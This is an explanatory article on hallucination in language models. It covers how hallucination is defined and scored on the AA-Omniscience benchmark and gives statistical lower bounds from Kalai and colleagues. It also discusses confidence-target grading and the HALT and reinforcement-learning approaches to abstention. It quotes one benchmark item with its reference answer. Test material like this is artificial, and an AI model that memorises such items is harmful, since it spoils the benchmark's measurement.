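# Reducing hallucination in language models, and whether it can be eliminated

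## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is false, and the false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, tend to read exactly like the true ones. A model may, for example, cite a specific page of a book that doesn't exist. Developers have found several ways to make hallucinations rarer, but researchers disagree about whether any method could eliminate them.

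The harm from hallucination is easiest to count in court cases. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 cases in US courts that involved citations made up by AI, compared with about 200 twelve months before. Voss also reports that one sanctions order cost two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases.

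### How a language model writes

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token; a rare surname may take four or five. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might put 93% on "Canberra", 4% on "Sydney" and spread the rest over thousands of others (the numbers are only for illustration). The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

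P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to choose less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and higher values give the others more of a chance. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, normally runs ordinary models at 0 and "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, at 0.6 (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Lowering the temperature does not cure hallucination, because if the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" the highest probability, the program will always choose it at temperature 0.

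The basic loop doesn't check tokens against facts about the world or remove a token it has already written. Once the model wrongly writes "Sydney", it computes every later token from text that includes the mistake, so a fluent continuation will usually be consistent with it.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, an enormous quantity of text from the web, books and computer code. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model picks up facts as a by-product of this process, and they are spread across the parameters rather than stored in a list that can be looked up. A model at this stage is called a base model. It continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions,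 so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then commonly score many of its own replies and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. At this stage they have a good deal of influence over abstention, which is when the model declines to answer or says "I don't know". A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Closed-book answering means that the model answers from its parameters alone, without search or documents.

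### What the word covers

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Many errors fall outside this definition, such as an essay with no argument or a program that crashes, because neither is a false statement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of a benchmark described below, distinguishes the two kinds of error by usefulness: a model should never make up factual information, but an attempt at a new piece of code can be worth having even if it might not work. Some errors belong to both kinds. A wrong sum that a model states as fact is an arithmetic slip that also meets the definition of a hallucination.

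Truth differs from faithfulness, which is agreement with a text that the model was given. If a company report gives the wrong year for a merger, a summary that repeats the year is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful. Published scores for the accuracy of summaries measure faithfulness, although their makers often call the failures hallucinations too. The same organisation can use the word in both senses. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, checks each document an AI agent drafts against the case file. It counts as hallucinations any contradictions of the file, any material wrongly attributed to it, and any specific claims about the matter that have no basis in the file. The check does not cover citations to case law, so it could record no hallucinations in a brief that relies on an invented precedent, an error for which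 lawyers have been fined.

To lie is to assert something one believes is false, normally so that somebody else will believe it, whereas a model that hallucinates may have no better answer stored anywhere. This difference is hard to detect in practice. The broad definition is based only on the output, and a reader cannot tell from a wrong date whether the model invented it or gave it despite having the right one. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what happens inside the model. Fiction is easier to distinguish from hallucination, since a novel does not present an invented court as fact, while a biography does present an invented quotation that way.

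Many people dislike the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a model answering a question about tax law is not perceiving anything. Some critics prefer *confabulation*, the clinical term for what happens when some patients with damaged memories fill a gap with an invented recollection and believe it. This better describes text a model produces when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't cover falsehoods the model learned from its training data, such as a popular myth that appears on thousands of web pages.

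Defining a hallucination as a *guess* emphasises the model's choice to answer at all. This suits people who design tests, because a test can penalise guesses without penalising abstentions. However, some guesses are right, and a test gives them the same credit as answers the model knew, even though they were produced in the same way as wrong guesses. Another proposal would count only *confident errors*, so a false statement with an honest hedge would no longer be a hallucination. Whether this is fair depends on how well anyone can measure a model's confidence.

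These choices change the measured hallucination rate. If a model replies "probably 1987" when the answer is 1978, the reply counts as a hallucination when all false answers are counted, but not when only confident errors are.

### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Artificial Analysis built the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure separately how much a model can recall and how often it answers wrongly when recall fails. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries, each with one short answer. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or made sense only to someone holding the source text. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. Models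 answer closed-book and are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second model grades the replies. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted. The grader may use that category only when the reply contains no answer, so under the published wording "probably 28.0" would still be incorrect.

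Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partial ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues then define:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The paper's name for the net score is the Omniscience Index. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, which includes only the questions a model failed to get right. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. This makes it a reasonable measure of restraint but a bad measure of how often a user will encounter a falsehood, because that also depends on how many questions the model fails.

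People often misread the hallucination rate. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then credits Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142% of the questions. The rate actually covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered wrongly on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 reported in both that article and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Voss makes the same mistake in saying that Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, hallucinates "4.2% of the time". By Voss's own account, the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so its wrong answers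 can make up no more than about 2.3% of the total.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected errors in others. A different model now grades the answers. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Two models' results on the new version show how the denominator affects the hallucination rate. A vendor's compilation lists Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, at 48.3% correct with a hallucination rate of 4.3%. That rate is a share of the 51.7% of questions Argon did not answer correctly, so it gave false answers to 2.2% of all questions. The same compilation lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.4% correct with a rate of 70%. Fable did not answer 31.6% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to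 about 22% of all questions. Subtracting the percentage of false answers from the percentage of correct ones gives the models nearly equal scores, 46.1 for Argon and 46.3 for Fable.

Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows Argon's rate rounded to 4%. It has a newer leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

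| Model, on v1.1 | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 46.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 70% | 22% | 24% | 46.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% | 67 |

For Fable 5.1 there is also a first-hand figure, from the older question set. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67.2% correct and a rate of 72.6% there, which works out at about 24% of all questions answered wrongly. The picture is the same. (A little of that performance may belong to other models, since Anthropic's servers pass requests that trip a safety filter to an older Claude.)

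Argon and Fable 5.1 tie because the net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, and Fable 5.1 has 20 points more of each. Jackson and colleagues could have chosen a different penalty. Under this one, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, which may be too lenient for a setting such as a pharmacy. With a two-point penalty, Argon leads by about 44 to 24. With a half-point penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by about 57 to 47. Even Fable 5.2 falls behind Argon once the penalty is a bit more than three points, and a lawyer about to file a brief may well want a higher penalty than that.

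Still, Fable 5.2 gave more right answers than Fable 5.1 and many fewer wrong ones, so it did not just move along the same trade-off. Scores on the older question set rose quickly. In November 2025 the best of 36 models had a net score of 4.8, and only three were above zero. Before the question set's version changed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

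The hallucination rate can be misleading when comparing models that know different amounts. If Argon learned the answers to half the questions it now leaves unanswered or half-answered, and changed in no other way, its wrong answers would stay at 2.2% of all questions. But the questions it fails, which are the rate's denominator, would shrink to 27% of the total, so its hallucination rate would nearly double, to about 8%. A smaller effect of this kind appeared between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rate that Artificial Analysis measured rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, while wrong answers rose from 22% to just under 24% of all questions, an increase that the extra correct answers made up for.

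Very small models can do well on the rate by abstaining often. On the older board, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name, while the largest models have trillions. On the new board, a similarly small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%. A model that abstained every time would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues concede that this net score would have put it fourth out of their 36 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku is a real but less extreme example. Its rate was only 26%, among the lowest at the time, but its accuracy was 16%, which means that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

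None of these percentages applies to everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, so a model that gets 12% of them wrong will presumably do much better on the questions people usually ask. On the other hand, the instructions invite the model to abstain, and few people tell a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one.

### Three senses of elimination

People who argue about whether hallucination can be eliminated often have different targets in mind. At least three are in play:

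- In a bounded domain, elimination means no false answers to a defined set of questions, such as those a railway timetable can settle, while the system still answers enough of them to be worth using.
- On typical questions, it means an error rate as low as one likes without a loss of coverage. Name any tolerance, one falsehood in a thousand or one in a billion, and somebody could build a system that meets it on the kinds of question people really ask, without answering fewer of them.
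- On every possible question, it means that no question anyone could ever put would draw a false answer, including questions built to defeat the system.

A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A timetable service could be perfect in its domain and unreliable outside it. A system could err once in a billion typical questions and still always get some contrived question wrong. A proof that such a question must exist would therefore rule out elimination on every possible question, but it would not rule out meeting the target for typical questions. Success on one benchmark cannot establish any of the three. Argon's 2.2%, for example, is impressively low, but Argon answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

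The target has to include coverage because a one-line program that replies "I don't know" to everything never says anything false. If only falsehoods count, this useless program has eliminated hallucination for questions about the timetable, for typical questions and for every possible question. The first two targets exclude it because they require coverage. The target for every possible question, as stated, has no such requirement, so anyone who claims to prove that target unreachable has to say whether the system is allowed to abstain.

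## Why pretraining produces false statements

A program that always replies "I don't know" never says anything false, and neither does one that only recites sentences from an error-free library. Anyone who argues that pretraining leads to hallucination therefore has to explain why it doesn't produce such a program. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a statistical explanation for one narrow class of facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to errors in general, and to models that answer questions and can abstain.

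One explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for matching the mix of statements in ordinary text, which is full of one-off details. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard. But a model that has learned the pattern of such posts will also write new ones, and nearly all of these will be false because the model has no information about what strangers ate.

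### The Is-It-Valid reduction

The proof by Kalai and colleagues is a reduction, a proof that ties the difficulty of one task to that of another. It shows that a model that rarely writes false statements can also distinguish true statements from false ones. So where nothing in the training text separates the two, the model must write false statements.

A finite set of plausible statements consists of valid statements, V, and errors, E. An honest "I don't know" belongs in V. Assume the training examples come from a stream of text that contains only valid statements. For each statement x, let p(x) be its share of that stream and q(x) the probability that the model writes it. The model's error rate, err, is the sum of q(x) over all errors.

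Now set a test. Half of its items come from the same stream as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is to label each item as valid or invalid. Nobody has to build a separate classifier for this, because the model's own probabilities will do: label a statement valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Write err_IIV for the share of items that this rule mislabels. Then:

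err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training stream above it.

The factor of 2 appears when the rule labels a false statement valid. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the rule's.

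Suppose the rule labels some true statements invalid, and these make up 30% of the training stream and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be false.

The formula can be checked on a single birthday. Suppose the training text never mentions when a certain person was born, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_IIV is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the formula gives a floor of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for the model's error rate. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

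None of this depends on how the model is built or on the fact that it writes one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, writing one token at a time matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time, even though it may seem to cause hallucination. A model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on", for example, can hardly continue without supplying a date.

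### Why training keeps miscalibration small

Calibration usually means that probabilities match frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The reduction requires a much weaker condition, that the model's output and the training stream agree at one threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability meets it.

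Pretraining pushes a model towards this agreement because of the quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log q(x) over the training stream, and it is high when the model gives low probabilities to text that actually turns up. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold. Multiply q(x) by a factor s for every statement in A, then rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. The loss becomes:

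loss(s) = loss(1) − p(A) · log s + log(1 + (s − 1) · q(A))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is q(A) − p(A), and δ is the absolute value of that slope. If 70% of the training stream lies in A but only 60% of the model's output does, the slope is negative, so raising s slightly will lower the loss. Training keeps making adjustments that lower the loss, so if the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, training should settle where δ is close to zero.

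This explains why pretraining doesn't produce a program that always says "I don't know". If the training text always states the birthday, such a program assigns all its probability to a reply that the text never contains, so its loss is very high. The program makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound, because its δ is 1 and the floor on its error rate is therefore below zero.

### Birthdays and the singleton rate

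The reduction gives a useful number only when someone can work out how often the labelling rule fails. Kalai and colleagues do this for facts with no pattern behind them. In their "arbitrary facts" model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

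The floor depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. (Examples that abstain do not count as singletons.) Einstein's birthday turns up again and again, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. For N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%, every training method satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

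Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. For birthdays it is 364. Suppose that the singleton rate is 20% and that there are 100 million training examples:

- The term for the wrong dates is 2/364, or 0.55%.
- The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the term for sample size is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46%.
- That leaves 20% − 0.55% − 1.46%, a floor of about 18%, minus δ.

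A well-calibrated base model would therefore answer at least 18% of these questions wrongly, if people asked about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. This minimum depends on the size of the sample, and the same formula gives under 8% for one million examples and just over 19% for ten billion.

The floor depends on facts the model has seen once because their share of the training examples estimates the probability of facts it has never seen, which are the ones it gets wrong. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, a birdwatcher's log might have 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species that appear nowhere else in the log. If any given entry had been the latest, it would have been a new species only if no other entry matched it. That is true of 200 of the 1,000 entries, so the next sighting has about a 20%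 chance of being a new species. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass. With 100 million examples, the Good-Turing estimate is within 0.06 percentage points of the true missing mass 99% of the time.

A singleton rate of 20% means that about 20% of fresh text of this sort will concern facts absent from the training data. Training cannot depend on answers it never included, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. No labelling rule fixed beforehand can do better than chance on them. The rule therefore fails on half of this part of the test, and doubling that half gives the whole part, so the floor is roughly the missing mass.

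The program that only recites its training text has a floor of zero, but only because its δ is high. All of its output concerns facts in that text, while 20% of the stream concerns facts outside it, so its δ is about 20%.

Nobody could prove a much higher lower bound on the error rate from the same premises. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple method that memorises every answer in the training data. For a person not in the data, it either abstains, as often as the training text does, or picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the example above it errs at most 20.1% of the time.

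The original theorem of Kalai and Vempala has a similar form. They call the singleton rate the monofact rate, and for n training documents with at most one fact each they prove, again with 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Their version leaves out questions and abstentions, and it measures calibration at every level of probability instead of one. It works well for claims about who ate which sandwich, where and on what day, because the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones. It is useless for birthdays, which have only 364 falsehoods for each truth. The third term then subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which more than cancels a monofact rate of 20%. The 2025 version subtracts only about half a point, so it improves on the earlier result as well as generalising it.

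### An empirical test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They first used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The training statements were film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and then had it generate another 10,000. As the singleton rate increased from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

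The 50% hallucination rate is consistent with the theorem because the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration. A calibrated model with a singleton rate of 100% should hallucinate almost all the time. The theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate and doesn't predict the actual one. Miao and Kearns tested only the direction of each effect because the precise coefficients varied a great deal with the model and the data.

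Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating part of the training data. When they counted 312 of 5,000 film statements twice, the bigram models' hallucinations fell by half in some cases, because the models became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced them more often. They then fine-tuned four small language models, two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the smaller T5's hallucinations by roughly 40%.

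The model's recall stayed as accurate as it was before the repetition, but a model trained normally for the same time kept improving. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition late in training made hallucinations more frequent, and repetition early in training cut them by only 8% to 10%. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the technique's effect on a current model.

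*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their theory published in *Nature*, says that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship. (Kalai and Vempala were the two reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper.) That seems fair for the direction of the relationship, but nobody has shown that the floor gives the right number for a frontier model. Its developers would need to count how often each fact appears in trillions of tokens of training text.

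### Causes other than missing facts

A model can also fail because it cannot represent the pattern, however much text it sees. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. If a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct, so if both openings are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. When every question has exactly one valid answer and abstaining is not an option, the calibration term drops out of the theorem, so making such a model less calibrated would not help.

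Letter counting is a milder case of the same problem. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate inputs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, correctly found one D without needing more facts, because it used a better procedure and spelled the word out letter by letter.

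Other questions can't be answered with any feasible amount of computation. Suppose the training text contains many messages encrypted with a secure cipher, each followed by its correct decryption. A calibrated model will learn to answer a decryption request with text that looks like a decryption. Without the key it can only guess, so the reduction implies an error rate close to 100% when there are many possible messages.

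The analysis so far assumes that the training text is true, but much real training text isn't. The singleton rate doesn't capture errors that a model learns from popular myths, because those errors come from repetition, not rarity. Kalai and colleagues offer no theorem about these errors, though they note that post-training has reduced some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

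### How well the premises hold

The assumption that the training data is error-free is the least troubling. If a model must make errors even when it learns from perfect text, adding falsehoods to that text is unlikely to make it more accurate.

The assumption that facts have no pattern is harder to accept. Some people eat the same lunch every day, for example, and a model can learn that. Kalai and Vempala concede that real facts overlap and are often mildly predictable, and that real-world messiness could make the minimum rate lower than their theorem implies. They also assume regularity, which means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the text. Without the assumption about frequency, the error term grows with the size of the corpus. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this weaker bound becomes vacuous once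 the corpus is large enough.

The theorem fits the contrast between birthdays and national capitals, since every capital appears in the training data many times and models rarely get one wrong. It does not fit the best-known hallucinations. Models became notorious for inventing references, yet few real references should appear only once in the training data, because a published article is usually listed on its authors' web pages, on their CVs and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason why pretraining must lead to invented references. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store titles less reliably than a database would, which is a problem of memory rather than missing evidence. Presumably the theorem also fails to explain many of the invented court cases that lawyers have cited, since important court decisions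 get cited in later ones.

More training data won't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

Even where the floor holds, it applies to an average over questions weighted by how often they occur in the training text, so it is not the error rate users would experience. Kalai and colleagues admit that this weighting is unrealistic and expect errors to be more common when real questions follow a different distribution. But if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a base model could easily do better than its average over the whole corpus.

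The evidence that pretrained models are calibrated is good but indirect. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training with reinforcement learning made it less so. But choosing among A, B, C and D is much simpler than generating facts, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure of miscalibration is infeasible to compute for many models. The δ of the later theorem is easier to estimate, by comparing samples of training text with samples of the model's output. Setting the threshold, though, requires knowing the number of plausible errors, which is easy to count for birthdays but practically impossible to count for biographies.

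### Why the result applies only to base models

A model can avoid false answers if it is not calibrated. In the birthday example, a model with no false answers would need a δ of at least 18%, and developers can build one. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but post-training can raise it again by teaching the model to abstain where the training text would have given a date. Kalai and Vempala warn in their introduction that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues go further and say that it is inevitable only for base models. They attribute the hallucination that remains after post-training largely to tests that reward guessing.

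Their counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is a database of questions and answers connected to a calculator. The system answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculations such as 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. It would model ordinary text very poorly, so it is badly miscalibrated, as the theorem requires. It can be useful within its domain, but it would leave most of the questions that people ask a chatbot unanswered.

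## Training models to abstain instead of guessing

Developers can teach a model to abstain in post-training, yet the assistants they release still guess. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to build a model that always guesses.

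### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A binary grader gives every reply either 0 or 1, and every abstention 0. If any other reply has a chance of earning the point, its expected score is above 0, so abstaining is never the best reply, however doubtful the test-taker is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular benchmarks score abstention and found that nine give no credit for it. These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, where a software fix either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but even its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains a falsehood. Several of the other nine also use a language model as grader, which may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

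Guessing can make a model slightly more accurate while adding many errors. Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on only 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks first by accuracy, with a lead of 2 percentage points, but its error rate is 49 percentage points higher. If each right answer earned one point, deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong one would reverse the ranking.

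The weakest step in the argument is the one from benchmarks to training. Benchmark scores don't directly change a model's parameters. Developers plausibly use them to choose between versions of a model, and much of the reinforcement learning in post-training uses the same kind of right-or-wrong check as its reward. Still, the 2025 paper's argument is based on the scoring rules, without an experiment that trains one model under each rule and compares them.

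### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a penalty for errors into the benchmarks people already use, and to state it in the question. The instructions would name a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

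Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, and this simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9 points. (The first version of the paper misprints the middle penalty as 2, which would correspond to a target of two-thirds.)

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
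|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two targets and abstain under the third. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading corresponds to t = 0, where any guess is worth making.

India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers, and researchers had already used such penalties in specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, because developers otherwise have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for one penalty will lose to another model under a different one. When the penalty is stated, a single model can be best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check it by asking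 the same questions under several penalties and comparing the error rates.

The net score on AA-Omniscience amounts to a confidence target of 0.5, but it comes from a specialised test. Harvey LAB-AA, the legal benchmark, comes closer to building a penalty into ordinary work. In the benchmark's current version, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it passes every other criterion. This rewards a model for leaving a doubtful claim out of an otherwise good brief, but not for abstaining from the whole task, since a blank page and a brief with a material hallucination both get zero.

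### Unfamiliar facts and HALT

A model has to learn to abstain in training, since tests can only reward it for doing so. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on good answers, including some that read "I don't know". This can backfire if the people who write the answers know things that the model doesn't. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a 2024 paper by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, found that it broadly does. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first, but the rate later rises.

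A likely reason is that each unfamiliar example trains the model to give a specific answer that it doesn't have stored. After enough of these examples, it will do the same for questions outside the training set. Conversely, labelling questions "I don't know" when the model has the answers trains it to abstain when it could answer correctly. The right label depends on which answers a model has stored, so a developer can't use the same examples for every model.

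*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way to build the examples from the model's own answers. The procedure for each training question is:

1. The pretrained model drafts an answer after seeing four examples of the right format.
2. Another program cuts the draft into fragments, such as single facts in a biography or steps in a calculation.
3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a reference, such as the person's full Wikipedia article or a worked solution.
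4. The researchers' software removes what is wrong, and the remainder becomes the answer that the model learns to give.

The last step depends on how the fragments are related. If a biography has a false birthplace, the software deletes that fact and leaves the others. In a mathematical solution, later steps rely on earlier ones, so the software cuts everything from the first error onwards and adds the words "Unsure from here". The model learns to do the same, and after training it needs no extra computation to decide when to stop.

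Developers can choose how cautious the model should be by sampling several drafts for each question, ranking them by the share of correct fragments, and picking the one at a chosen position in the ranking. If they always pick the worst draft, the model learns to stop at any point where it sometimes goes wrong, whereas always picking the best teaches it to continue whenever it has a chance of being correct.

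The researchers tested four open models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and programming. A single Llama3-70B model tuned for caution had 87% of its fragments correct across the four areas, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, roughly the amount of correct content it included, was about half as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if the ordinarily tuned model gave 51 true statements and 49 false ones, the cautious model would give about 27 true and 4 false, leaving out 24 true statements along with 45 false ones.

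That may well be a good trade for a medical summary, but HALT's gain over simpler methods is smaller. The researchers combined correctness and completeness into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. On this score, HALT beat the alternatives by 4% on average. These included a method that abstains from whole questions and one that cuts fragments off the end of answers until they are as short as HALT's. The checker, Llama3-405B, also makes mistakes. On 300 hand-labelled answers from each area, it mislabelled between 0.27 and 1.14 fragments per answer on average, and some of those errors presumably end up in the training examples.

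### Rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's own replies, doesn't need an example answer for every question. Developers use it to train reasoning models, and in 2025 it seemed to be making hallucination worse. In OpenAI's tests, its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse* treated this result as a mystery. OpenAI's system card for the two new models lists hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. One would expect both increases from a model that had somewhat more knowledge and was much more likely to attempt an answer.

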